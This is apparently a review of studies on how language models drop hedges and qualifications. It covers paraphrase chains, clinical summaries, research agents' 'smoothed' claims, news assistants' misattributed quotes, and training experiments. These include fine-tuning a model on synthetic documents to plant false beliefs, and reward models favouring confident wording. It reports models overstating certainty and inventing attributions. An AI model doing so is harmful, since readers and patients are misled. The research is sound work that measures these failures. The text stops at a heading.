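Text that one model has rewritten may later pass through another. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model paraphrase its own output, producing five successive versions. Scientific findings changed mostly in the first round. The share of X-ray sentences that sounded more certain than the original kept growing, from 20% to 40% for Claude Haiku. In one example, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became effusions that "may be present" and then effusions that "are present". Each step is small, and a model that is given only the previous version cannot recover how tentative the radiologist was.

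If each round had an independent 20% chance of strengthening a sentence, and no later round weakened it again, 67% of sentences would be stronger after five rounds ($1 - 0.8^5$). The lower figure of 40% suggests that some sentences are much easier to strengthen than others, which is plausible because half of them were confident to begin with. Hedges and similar markers were also about three times as dense in the X-ray sentences as in the scientific findings, so repeated paraphrasing had more of them to remove.

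The team also tested larger models from three of the families on news versions of findings and paraphrases of X-ray sentences. Subtracting the published increases from the totals gives the decreases:

| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | X-rays: more certain | X-rays: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 25% | 20% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
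| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23% | 21% | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 24% | 10% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 49% | 27% | 15% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

In the Claude family, the larger models distorted news versions less, almost entirely because they raised certainty less often. GPT-5.4 changed about as many news versions as the smallest model in its family, but lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it. On X-ray sentences, it raised certainty more than five times as often as it lowered it. Many of these results show models exaggerating certainty, but the pattern doesn't hold for every model and task.

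Belem's 2024 experiment had raised the possibility that models strengthen claims they already accept. To test this, the team asked each model how far it supported or opposed each scientific finding, and compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The two had no meaningful relationship (a rank correlation of about −0.1, where 1 would be a perfect match), so a model was no more likely to turn "may" into "is" when it agreed with the finding.

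This result counts against one explanation but does not rule out a related one. Peters and colleagues suggest that developers may train models to trust scientific sources, as a defence against misinformation, and that this could make models overrate scientific claims. If a model trusted all published findings about equally, it might strengthen them all, and comparing one finding with another would not reveal the effect.

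### Uncertain diagnoses

In a medical record, "possible pneumonia" may lead to another scan, and "pneumonia" to treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 clinical documents, including discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. They used a set of rules to find 9,184 conditions or findings with a cue that showed how certain the writer was:

| Level | Examples of cues | Number |
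|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of", "denies" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "possible", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Undetermined | "unclear", "indeterminate" | 467 |
| Under evaluation only | "rule out", "?" | 706 |

Three models summarized the documents for the next clinician and rewrote them for patients. For each condition that a model kept, the researchers checked whether it had also kept the level of certainty. In a second round, they added instructions to the prompt, including "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements."

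| Task and model | Conditions kept | Of these, level kept | Of these, stated as definite | Level kept with added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 43% | 42% | 63% |
| Summary, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 46% | 38% | 63% |
| Summary, gpt-oss-120b | 53% | 44% | 38% | 56% |
| Patient version, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 34% | 45% | 43% |
| Patient version, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 39% | 43% | 46% |
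| Patient version, gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 38% | 43% | 48% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all conditions that reached the reader at the right level of certainty. With the ordinary prompt, this was between 11% and 24%. Some of the omissions were surely sensible, because a short summary can't repeat every finding that a doctor ruled out. The omissions in the patient versions are harder to excuse, because the prompt asked for plainer language "without changing its meaning" and did not ask for a shorter text.

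When a model got the level of certainty wrong, it usually removed the cue altogether. Smaller shifts toward certainty affected 4% to 6% of the conditions that the models kept, and shifts toward more doubt affected about 1% to 2%. These categories don't account for 8% to 16% of the kept conditions. Du and colleagues don't break the results down by level, and over a third of the conditions in their collection are firm negatives such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so the figures don't show how often the models kept "possible".

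An ordinary similarity score would not have shown much of this. The added instructions raised the share of levels kept in Gemini's summaries by 17 points, while their similarity to the source rose by less than two points, from about 85% to 86%.

### Recognizing a hedge and keeping it

Du and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could recognize the cues. They gave it 500 short extracts, 100 for each level, and asked it for the level of a named condition in each. It was right 78% of the time. With the ordinary prompts, it had kept the right level for only 39% of conditions in patient versions and 46% in summaries.

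The different mixtures of cues in the two tests probably don't account for the gap. Gemini scored about 95 out of 100 on firm negatives and 67 on "possibly present". Weighted by how common each of the five levels is in the full collection, its scores still average about 79. Handling many cues at once isn't an obvious explanation either, since accuracy rose slightly when the model classified up to five extracts together. But a full document is longer than five extracts, and nobody points out the important phrases.

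The 78% may even understate what the model can recognize. The model had most trouble separating "probably" from "possibly", and a model that confuses those two can still distinguish both from "definitely". The published lists of cues are themselves inconsistent about this boundary, placing "suspicious for" at one level in the main list and at another in the appendix.

The added instructions raised Gemini's score for summaries from 46% to 63%, even though they didn't define "possible" or "likely". This is the best evidence that the model can recognize more distinctions than it preserves. At least part of the original loss occurred because the model could tell these words apart but didn't treat the difference as something the summary had to preserve. Du and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

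This explanation works less well for patient versions, where the instructions raised Gemini's score by only seven points. Rewriting "cannot exclude pulmonary embolism" in everyday words while keeping the same degree of doubt may be harder than labelling the phrase. Du and colleagues also gave the recognition test only to Gemini, so the other two models may have misunderstood more than Gemini did.

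### Where the results conflict

The two medical tests gave quite different results. Claude Haiku stated as definite 45% of the conditions it kept in Du and colleagues' patient versions, but it changed the certainty of only 20% of the X-ray sentences it put into plain language for Belem and colleagues. Half of those X-ray sentences were confident from the start, which could explain much of the difference. The checking method may matter too. A judge that reads both versions will probably recognize "there's a chance of pneumonia" as a hedge, but a search for listed cues could miss it and count the hedge as lost.

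The studies also disagree about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized summary were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. For example, if half of the summaries were generalized at 0.7, about 19% would be generalized at 0. They recommend 0 for important work. Belem and colleagues found instead that greedy decoding increased distortion of certainty by 9% to 20%, mostly by making sentences more certain.

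Both results could be right. When a model summarizes an abstract, the most probable wording may often be the abstract's own, including its past tense. In Belem and colleagues' scientific tasks, the models had to avoid copying or write like a journalist, so the most probable wording may have been a plain, confident statement. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by varying both the temperature and the ban on copying in one experiment. A temperature of 0 is evidently not enough to preserve hedges, since Du and colleagues ran all their models at 0 and the models still turned about two in five of the conditions they kept into definite statements.

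Asking for accuracy also had opposite effects. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the instruction not to introduce inaccuracies almost doubled the odds of a generalized summary, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 46% to 87%. They compare this to people who try not to think of a pink elephant and can think of nothing else. Length could also explain the increase if the instruction led to more detailed summaries, because a single present-tense result is enough for a summary to count as generalized. If each sentence had a 10% chance of containing one, a five-sentence summary would count 41% of the time and a ten-sentence one 65% of the time.

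Belem and colleagues added three instructions in turn: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate (invent content), and to preserve the degree of certainty. Together they reduced distortion from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news versions. The first two are about as vague as Peters and Chin-Yee's instruction, but they did no harm. They made both increases and decreases in certainty less common, though the two became about equally common only when the third was added. About four in ten sentences were still distorted, so this balance doesn't guarantee that any particular sentence keeps its original certainty.

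It is therefore reasonable to tell a model to keep the hedges. None of the three studies tested the equivalent instruction for scope, such as "keep the sample, the dose and the length of the trial". Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers could add a hidden instruction to summarize results in the past tense. This would greatly improve results on their measure, because the measure depends on tense. LLaMA's sentence about dulaglutide, for example, would pass if "is" were changed to "was", but it would still lack the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with placebo.

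No model did best throughout. Claude came out best in the study of overgeneralization, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the two highest rates of certainty distortion in news versions and kept the fewest levels of certainty in patient versions. These are different Claude models, and nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 experiment with newer ones. (The later survey by Peters and colleagues asked models to rate conclusions, not to summarize them.)

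Two of the studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, which allows a more direct comparison. The model broadened the claims in 71 of 80 medical abstracts and narrowed them in only two. However, it raised and lowered the certainty of scientific findings about equally often, and it made X-ray sentences less certain more often than it made them more certain. The same model can therefore make claims much broader without making them more confident, and a test of its hedging would not reveal the broadening.

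## Audits of research agents and news assistants

Each summary or rewrite in those experiments had a single source. A research agent searches the web, collects many sources and writes a report with citations. Like a summarizer, it can drop a "may" or a sample size from any of these sources. It can also reach a conclusion that appears in none of them, so there is no original sentence to compare it with.

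### Smoothed claims

Suppose an agent's report on the back-pain drug cites ten trials. The drug reduced pain in six short trials, its effect wore off in two longer ones, and it did nothing in two with elderly patients. The agent concludes "The drug reduces back pain" and cites the six short trials for that conclusion. A reader who checks those citations will find that all six support it.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call such a claim "smoothed". It has to meet three conditions:

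1. It states a conclusion that the agent reached by combining evidence.
2. Some of the evidence supports at least part of it.
3. As a whole, it is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

The second condition separates smoothing from pure invention. To measure it, they built a chain of model calls named SmoothScore, which has five steps:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, along with their hedges.
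2. For each conclusion, one pass through every document the report cites looks for supporting evidence. A second, "skeptic" pass looks for evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion.
3. A model lists the aspects of the question that the documents discuss, such as how long the relief lasts or who gets it.
4. It sorts the evidence from both passes under those aspects.
5. A judge model reads the sorted evidence and scores the claim by the smallest change that would make it faithful.

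Sorting by aspect matters because a simple count of documents for and against would put the two long trials and the two trials with elderly patients in one pile, although they limit the claim in different ways. The scores run from 1 to 5:

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty or comparison, but keep the direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially, or make it explicitly mixed |
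| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe. (The judge agreed with one human annotator about as well as a second annotator did.)

### Seven systems on four benchmarks

They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5), all with web search, as well as Google's Gemini Deep Research and two open agents, DR Tulu and QUEST. The 125 questions came from four benchmarks and mostly asked for overviews or comparisons of research. Adding up the published scores of 3, 4 and 5 gives the share of materially smoothed claims:

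| System | ResearcherBench | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 29% | 32% | 23% | 23% |
| Sol | 27% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Opus 5.5 | 52% | 45% | 52% | 54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 60% | 46% | 54% | 58% |
| QUEST | 55% | 64% | 68% | 73% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 69% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 90% | 85% | 92% |

In each of the 28 combinations, at least 22% of claims were materially smoothed. The last two columns rest on only about 100 claims per system, so small differences there mean little, but the gap between Gemini and the rest is far too large to be chance. Most of Gemini's smoothed claims scored 3, meaning the main point was still defensible with the right qualification. Between 22% and 35% of its claims were severely smoothed, compared with 1% to 4% for Luna and Sol.

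The number of documents cited doesn't seem to explain Gemini's scores. Gemini cited the most, 31 to 49 per report against Luna's 9 to 15, which gives the skeptic pass more material to search for objections. But within each system, reports with more citations didn't score worse on the whole (the correlation was 0.03). QUEST cited only about ten documents per report and still smoothed more than half of its claims.

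A more serious problem is that SmoothScore removes attribution before it scores a claim. The model's instructions for the first step are to drop phrases such as "studies show" and "X's experiments found that". An extractor that follows this rule may reduce "One small trial found that the drug reduces pain" to "The drug reduces pain" before passing it to the judge. Some claims that SmoothScore flags may therefore have been more careful in the report than in the version the judge received.

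### Three ways to smooth

Singha Roy and colleagues describe three recurring patterns. In unsupported composition, an agent joins separate findings into a conclusion that nobody has tested. One report stated that combining three techniques for reducing the computation AI models need would let the models grow to enormous size without becoming much slower. The sources showed that each technique saves computation in certain settings. None of them included a test of all three together, and each technique also adds some computation.

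Scope expansion means overgeneralizing from a few comparisons to a whole class. One report claimed that models based on self-attention (the mechanism behind most current language models) need "substantially fewer parameters" than the alternatives and are less prone to overfitting. Some image models of this kind had done well with less computation in particular tests, but they often have as many parameters as the alternatives or more, and they can overfit badly when data are scarce.

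Premature closure mainly distorts how certain a claim is. Hospitals can train a shared model without pooling their patient records, but the records differ between hospitals, which makes the model worse. A report described one method as one that "fundamentally resolves" this problem while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the sources, the method reduces the problem and the privacy risk but doesn't eliminate either.

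Only the first of these patterns requires more than one finding. It resembles the step from "each of them will probably come" to "both will probably come", which some models accepted in the comprehension tests. It is also the hardest for a reader to catch, because every citation is accurate and the mistake is in how the findings are combined.

### Pages that agents cite without opening

An agent is unlikely to report a limitation it hasn't read. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none. It worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 pages (2%).

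These two figures aren't comparable, although the main text of the study compares them. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers could count only Sonnet's separate requests for full pages. As they explain in an appendix, they could not see how much of each page the search had already given it. Even when an agent opens a page, it may not see all of the text. QUEST visited 74% of the pages it cited on this benchmark, but a second model read them and passed on only extracts that matched what QUEST was looking for, so QUEST could easily miss an exception it didn't expect.

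To test whether reading helps, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 answer 61 of the questions again. In some runs they switched off the search and gave each model the full text of the documents that its own first report had cited. In some they added calibration instructions: state the conditions of each result, don't generalize beyond them, report disagreements, don't combine findings into something stronger, and avoid conclusive language unless the sources clearly warrant it. These are the shares of materially smoothed claims:

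| | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

For both models, the combined drop is larger than the sum of the two separate drops (17 points versus 10 for Luna, and 36 versus 27 for Sonnet 5). This makes sense if the models often lacked the qualifications and did not always keep the ones they had, much as Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized more hedges in medical records than it preserved. This experiment also tests a scope instruction, which the summarizing experiments did not, though it combines that instruction with several others.

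The instructions nearly describe what the judge penalizes, so some improvement was to be expected. Stronger evidence would be that readers or outside experts also preferred the results, and a separate experiment offers a little evidence of that kind. When Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports using evidence collected by SmoothScore, their scores on ResearcherBench's own expert-written criteria rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points. Revising without new material raised the scores by about a point or less, even though it also made the reports 50% longer. Using the collected evidence worked at least as well as using the full documents, which were at least five times as long, so an agent may not need to read everything if it is directed to the awkward parts.

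Singha Roy and colleagues write that the improved claims tend to keep their main point and add the missing limits. This is true of some of their examples. Luna first recommended a combination of privacy measures for hospitals as "the most credible approach". With the documents and the instructions, it recommended the same combination but added that the sources did not show that this removes the legal or technical barriers. In another example, about how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, the main point changed. The original report advised against permanently freezing parts of the network, while the new one listed freezing as an option. The sources contained good results for freezing, so adding a caveat to the original advice would not have been enough to correct it.

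### Conflicting and one-sided evidence

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, count disagreements among documents directly. A model splits an answer into small claims and labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each one. If $s_i$ documents support claim $i$ and $c_i$ contradict it, the two measures for an answer with $N$ claims are

$$
\text{CS-C} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s_i > 0 \text{ and } c_i > 0], \qquad \text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{c_i}{s_i + c_i}
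$$

CS-C is the share of claims on which the documents disagree, and CS-R also reflects how evenly they split. A claim with nine documents for it and one against adds as much to CS-C as a claim with five on each side, but only a fifth as much to CS-R. A document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it, so "Most people should get vaccinated, but some with severe allergies should not" can be counted as supported by documents on both sides.

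Singha Roy and colleagues object that a claim can be smoothed even when every document supports it. If all ten trials had lasted six weeks and found relief, "The drug reduces back pain" would get a perfect score of 0 on both measures, although nobody had tested the drug for longer. ConflictScore detects disagreement among sources, so it can't detect a gap that all of them share.

Liu and colleagues gave three models sets of conflicting web pages on 100 contentious topics and asked for short reports. The web pages disagreed on 50% to 56% of the claims in the reports. Instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out conflicts barely helped. This share fell from 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4-mini, and the most detailed instructions raised it from 54% to 56% for Qwen3-32B.

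This seems to contradict the large effect of instructions in the SmoothScore experiment, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A model that follows the instructions may write "A reports that the drug works, while B reports that it doesn't." The scoring program splits this into two claims, finds a document against each, and counts two conflicts. Taken literally, B's result doesn't contradict "A reports that the drug works", because "report" is a neutral verb. A measure that ignores this will penalize sentences that describe a disagreement fairly, so the experiment is weak evidence that instructions don't work.

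Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited finished products. They put 303 questions to nine search engines and research agents through the public websites and computed eight measures, among them whether the answer stays on the point and whether the system cites the sources it lists. Four bear most directly on epistemic scope. An answer to a debate question is one-sided if it doesn't contain statements both for and against, and overconfident if it is one-sided and also gets the top score for confident wording. A statement is unsupported if none of the listed sources backs it, and a citation is accurate if the cited page does. These are the results for the research agents in August 2025:

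| Agent | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 15% | 13% | 79% |
| YouChat | 63% | 20% | 75% | 72% |
| Perplexity | 63% | 6% | 98% | 58% |
| Gemini | 80% | 11% | 54% | 50% |
| Copilot | 95% | 0% | 90% | 62% |

Copilot gave only one side of the argument in 95% of its answers but was never overconfident by this definition. An answer can evidently hedge and still omit every opposing argument, so counting hedges would have made Copilot look like the most careful of the five.

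The figures in Perplexity's row are hard to believe together. If 58% of its citations were accurate but 98% of its relevant statements had no support, nearly all the accurate citations must belong to statements that DeepTRACE classed as irrelevant. That category was meant for filler such as "That's a great question!", so it is more likely that the model sorting the statements mislabelled some real content as irrelevant.

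### Attribution in news answers

In news, misattributing a claim is a serious error in itself, whether or not the claim is true. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested how well assistants attribute claims. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Their journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion and the separation of opinion from fact.

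They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common, at 31%, which includes answers that gave no source as well as those whose source did not contain the claim. Gemini accounts for much of this:

| | Gemini | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant problem | 76% | 36% | 37% | 30% |
| Significant sourcing problem | 72% | 24% | 15% | 15% |

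Without Gemini, the overall figures would be about 34% and 18%.

Quotation marks are the strictest form of attribution, because they commit the writer to the exact words. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. Perplexity quoted a British union leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation". She had said that they couldn't afford "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation". Perplexity's wording would pass as a paraphrase, though "compensation" is narrower than "mitigation". The same answer included two statements, attributed to the union and the city council, that the journalists could not find anywhere. ChatGPT quoted a Ukrainian minister correctly but attributed her words to President Zelensky.

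Journalists found a significant failure to separate opinion from fact in 6% of the answers. When Czech Radio asked Copilot what NATO does, the answer included the claim that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". This was a politician's opinion, taken from an interview, but the answer left out his name. This is the deletion described earlier for neutral reporting verbs.

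Assistants also added false attributions. Gemini wrote that "CBC News emphasizes" the role of climate change in the Los Angeles fires, although none of its five links led to CBC. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but presented this lack of coverage as a denial, writing that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute".

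The journalists' wording may explain part of this. They began each question with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without actually using its reporting. Gemini credited a broadcaster wrongly or in a way that couldn't be checked in 54% of its answers, while no other assistant did so in more than 4%. The request alone can't explain this difference, since all four assistants received it, but Gemini might well do better with users who don't name a source. The journalists were also judging products that compete with their employers for readers, which is a reason to give more weight to the documented examples than to the exact percentages.

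The assistants show signs of improvement. In an earlier BBC study of answers from December 2024, 51% had a significant problem, compared with 37% of the BBC's answers in the later study. Problems in separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. The BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first study and free versions in the second, so the change of product probably didn't cause the improvement. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and no repeat of the study seems to have appeared. Newer models have long since replaced those it tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

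### Search, instructions, model and question

Gemini had the worst results both in the news study and with SmoothScore, but these results aren't enough to conclude that Google's models overclaim. One product was a free chatbot from 2025 and the other a research agent from 2026. In each case the answer depended on the model, the company's built-in instructions, the user's question and the pages the search found. An auditor who sees only the finished answer can't tell which of these caused an error.

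The wording of a question can affect the answer. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when a user asked which of two methods "appears more promising and why", since an agent that has to choose one method is likely to drop whatever favors the other. DeepTRACE's debate questions often lean to one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" When the team asked GPT-5's research agent opposite versions of the same question, the agent gave one-sided answers to both. A person who asks for reasons on one side and gets them has received roughly what they requested, even if hearing the other side too would have served them better.

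The SmoothScore experiment comes closest to separating the causes, because it varied the documents and the instructions while keeping the model and the questions the same. With the full documents provided and search turned off, Sonnet 5 still smoothed 51% of its claims and Luna 23%, so the search tool doesn't explain the whole gap between them. It may explain part of the gap, because each model was reading the documents it had chosen earlier, and Sonnet had cited more than twice as many per report. Giving both models the same documents would show whether it does.

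Someone choosing between two products can ignore all this and compare the totals, provided the test questions resemble their own. A developer needs to know what causes the errors. If an agent overclaims because it has read only one paragraph of each page, training it to hedge more will probably make its reports vaguer without telling readers which patients the drug failed to help.

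## Training experiments on lost qualifications

Training could make a model lose qualifications in two ways. The model could train on thousands of pages that call a finding doubtful and still learn it as fact. Or it could learn the doubt but leave it out of its answers because later training rewarded firm ones. Learning a doubtful claim as fact matters mainly when a model answers from memory, since a model writing a summary has the source in its input. Rewards for firm answers could also affect summaries.

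### When the qualifier is sentences away

In pretraining, a model incurs a penalty for every token it fails to predict. For a text of $T$ tokens, the total penalty, or loss, is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Suppose a text reads "The drug may reduce pain". A model that gives "may" a probability of only 10% after "The drug" incurs a penalty of 2.3 for that word, so training pushes it toward "may". The hedge is one of the words the model has to predict.

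Suppose a text says "The drug reduces pain" and adds three sentences later that the trial had only 12 patients. If a model gives "reduces" a probability of 90%, its loss on that word is about 0.1. The caveat can't change that loss, because each prediction depends only on the words before it. If the caveat comes first, the model can lower its loss in two ways. It can make "reduces pain" more likely after "the drug" in all texts, or only in texts that mention a small trial. Both changes lower the loss on this text equally. Training would favor the second only if other texts mention the drug without the caveat and make a different claim.

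This argument comes from the formula, so experiments are still needed to show what a large model learns. The formula also gives some reward for linking the two sentences, since a model that has detected a weak claim can better predict the caveat that follows it.

### Documents marked as false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested an extreme version, in which the documents contained warnings that their contents were false. They had a language model write news articles, papers, textbook pages and similar documents set in a world where a false claim was true. The claims included egregious ones (gravity follows an inverse cube law), subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) and false accounts of recent events. For each claim, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with an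 equal number of ordinary web pages.

Without any warning, the model usually came to treat the claim as true. It used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it and defended it in arguments, though some of the egregious claims were easier to dislodge. The researchers then added various signs of falsity to the training texts:

| Training texts | Addition | What the model believed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
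| Documents | A sentence stating that the text is synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Egregious claims less, the rest about as much as before |
| Documents | The same sentence, with a summary of the false account and a list of its errors | The same |
| Chats | A warning in the question or in the answer | The same |
| Documents | A summary of the false account and an instruction to pretend it is true | No egregious claims, and the rest less on one of the tests |
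| Chats | The false account and an instruction to pretend it is true, placed before the conversation | None of the claims |

When the researchers asked models whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warning and recognized that the contents were false. But the warning had little influence on what the models learned. Similarly, Gemini recognized more hedges in medical records than it kept.

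Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend works because training then changes how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. They removed the instruction before testing. A simpler explanation may be that the model can predict the replies by copying from the false account in the prompt, which leaves less for the weights to learn. Copying can't explain everything, because a summary of the false account didn't help when it came with only a warning. A chat experiment with the full account but no instruction to pretend would help separate the two explanations.

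The results don't transfer directly to "may" in a medical paper. Belief in a claim typically appeared only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about it, which is realistic for a claim about statins but not for one from a single obscure trial. The model had also finished its ordinary training before the experiment began. The researchers asked a judge whether each answer fitted the true or the false version of the claim, and discarded ambiguous answers. If the warnings had taught the model to answer "that is disputed" more often, this measure might have missed it.

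### Learning which sources to trust

A writer can also qualify a claim by naming a source that readers distrust. Slocum and colleagues revised their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and found that the choice made no difference to what the model learned. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the model's belief somewhat, but that revision changed much more of the text than changing the sources did.

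Models can learn to favor a source if its record is visible in the training data. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text:

- definitions, which link an alias to a person and begin with one of two random strings, or tags
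- questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did (answer: queen)

In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the other tag never did. In a second stage, the model saw new definitions with both tags but no questions. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions had the reliable tag. Only the tag's record in the first stage could explain this. The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters.

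In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on aliases with a false definition than on aliases with no definition, so it had learned some of the unreliable source's falsehoods even though this hurt its predictions. On direct questions such as "What is the name of xyz?", it did best on aliases introduced with a tag it had never seen before, and the researchers could not explain why.

They also looked for a record of the source in the model's internal states. A simple classifier could tell from those states which tag had introduced an alias when the alias came before the tag, but not when the definition began with the tag. This failure is consistent with a model that has learned a claim and lost the attribution, but it is only weak evidence of this.

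In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used "is" and "is not" as tags, making the qualifier a plain negation inside the sentence. When asked directly who an alias was, the model showed that it had learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements. It showed no such difference on questions about that person's attributes, such as the country where they lived. Putting the qualifier next to the claim therefore helps, though apparently not with every question.

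*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar experiment with invented news outlets. "TechNews" and "BusinessNews" gave conflicting descriptions of fictional chatbots, and other training examples agreed with one or the other. The models learned to give the more reliable outlet's answer, even when that outlet was right only 75% of the time.

These results may not conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding about institutions. In the experiments with tags and outlets, other texts showed which source was right, but no such evidence supported the famous names in the synthetic documents. Forty thousand documents that all agree may also outweigh any effect of a name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used toy data, as they stress, and real web pages give much less clear evidence of which sources to trust.

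### Source labels in pretraining

Ordinary pretraining makes it hard for a model to learn where a claim came from. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, points out that developers usually remove information about each text's source. A model then has to tell sources apart mainly by style. The paper suggests trying conditional pretraining, in which each text comes with a label.

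*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that models learn more from the same amount of data when each page's web address is put in front of its text. The method, MeCo, includes the addresses for the first 90% of training and leaves them out for the last 10%, so that the finished model also works without them. Models might benefit because they learn which sources are useful, or because the addresses sort the texts into groups. Topic labels written by another model worked about as well as addresses, which suggests that much of the benefit has nothing to do with how trustworthy a source is.

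A later paper, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), compared web addresses with topic labels and scores for educational quality, and found that addresses made a model's predictions improve faster. *Beyond URLs* (2025) separated the site name, which tends to indicate quality and format, from the rest of the address, which tends to indicate the topic. Each part helped, and the full address helped more than the site name alone. The model's attention was highest on the opening characters that nearly all addresses share, but these did not help.

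Better predictions don't show that a model treats a claim from a forum more cautiously than one from an encyclopedia. A label at the top of a page is also far from the claims it qualifies, like Slocum and colleagues' warnings, so it may help a model predict the page without limiting what the model learns from those claims.

### From base models to preference training

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, is the classic study of overconfident wording. Its models are from 2023 or earlier, and its most useful part is the comparison of training stages. The researchers divided expressions of confidence into strengtheners, such as "I'm certain it's", and weakeners, such as "I think it's". Three GPT-3 models represented three stages: pretraining only (a base model), fine-tuning on sample answers, and preference training. The first two models used more weakeners than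 strengtheners, while the model with preference training used more strengtheners. LLaMA-2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat models.

Zhou and colleagues then tested an open reward model on questions about capital cities. Its average score was 4.03 for plain answers (those with no marker of confidence or doubt), 0.82 for strengthened answers and −1.86 for weakened ones. The high score for plain answers is hardly reassuring, because people in another of their experiments relied on plain answers about 90% of the time, as often as on answers that claimed certainty.

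The evidence about human raters is weaker. In the preference data behind that reward model, weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and strengtheners in 2.72% and 2.95%. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so a text with a weakener was chosen about 47% of the time and a text with a strengthener about 48%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty. A mild dislike of both kinds of marker would fit these figures nearly as well, although direct comparisons in the same data did favor strengtheners over weakeners by a few points. Raters may also have rejected some hedged answers because the answers were wrong, since people hedge more when they are unsure.

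### Current reward models

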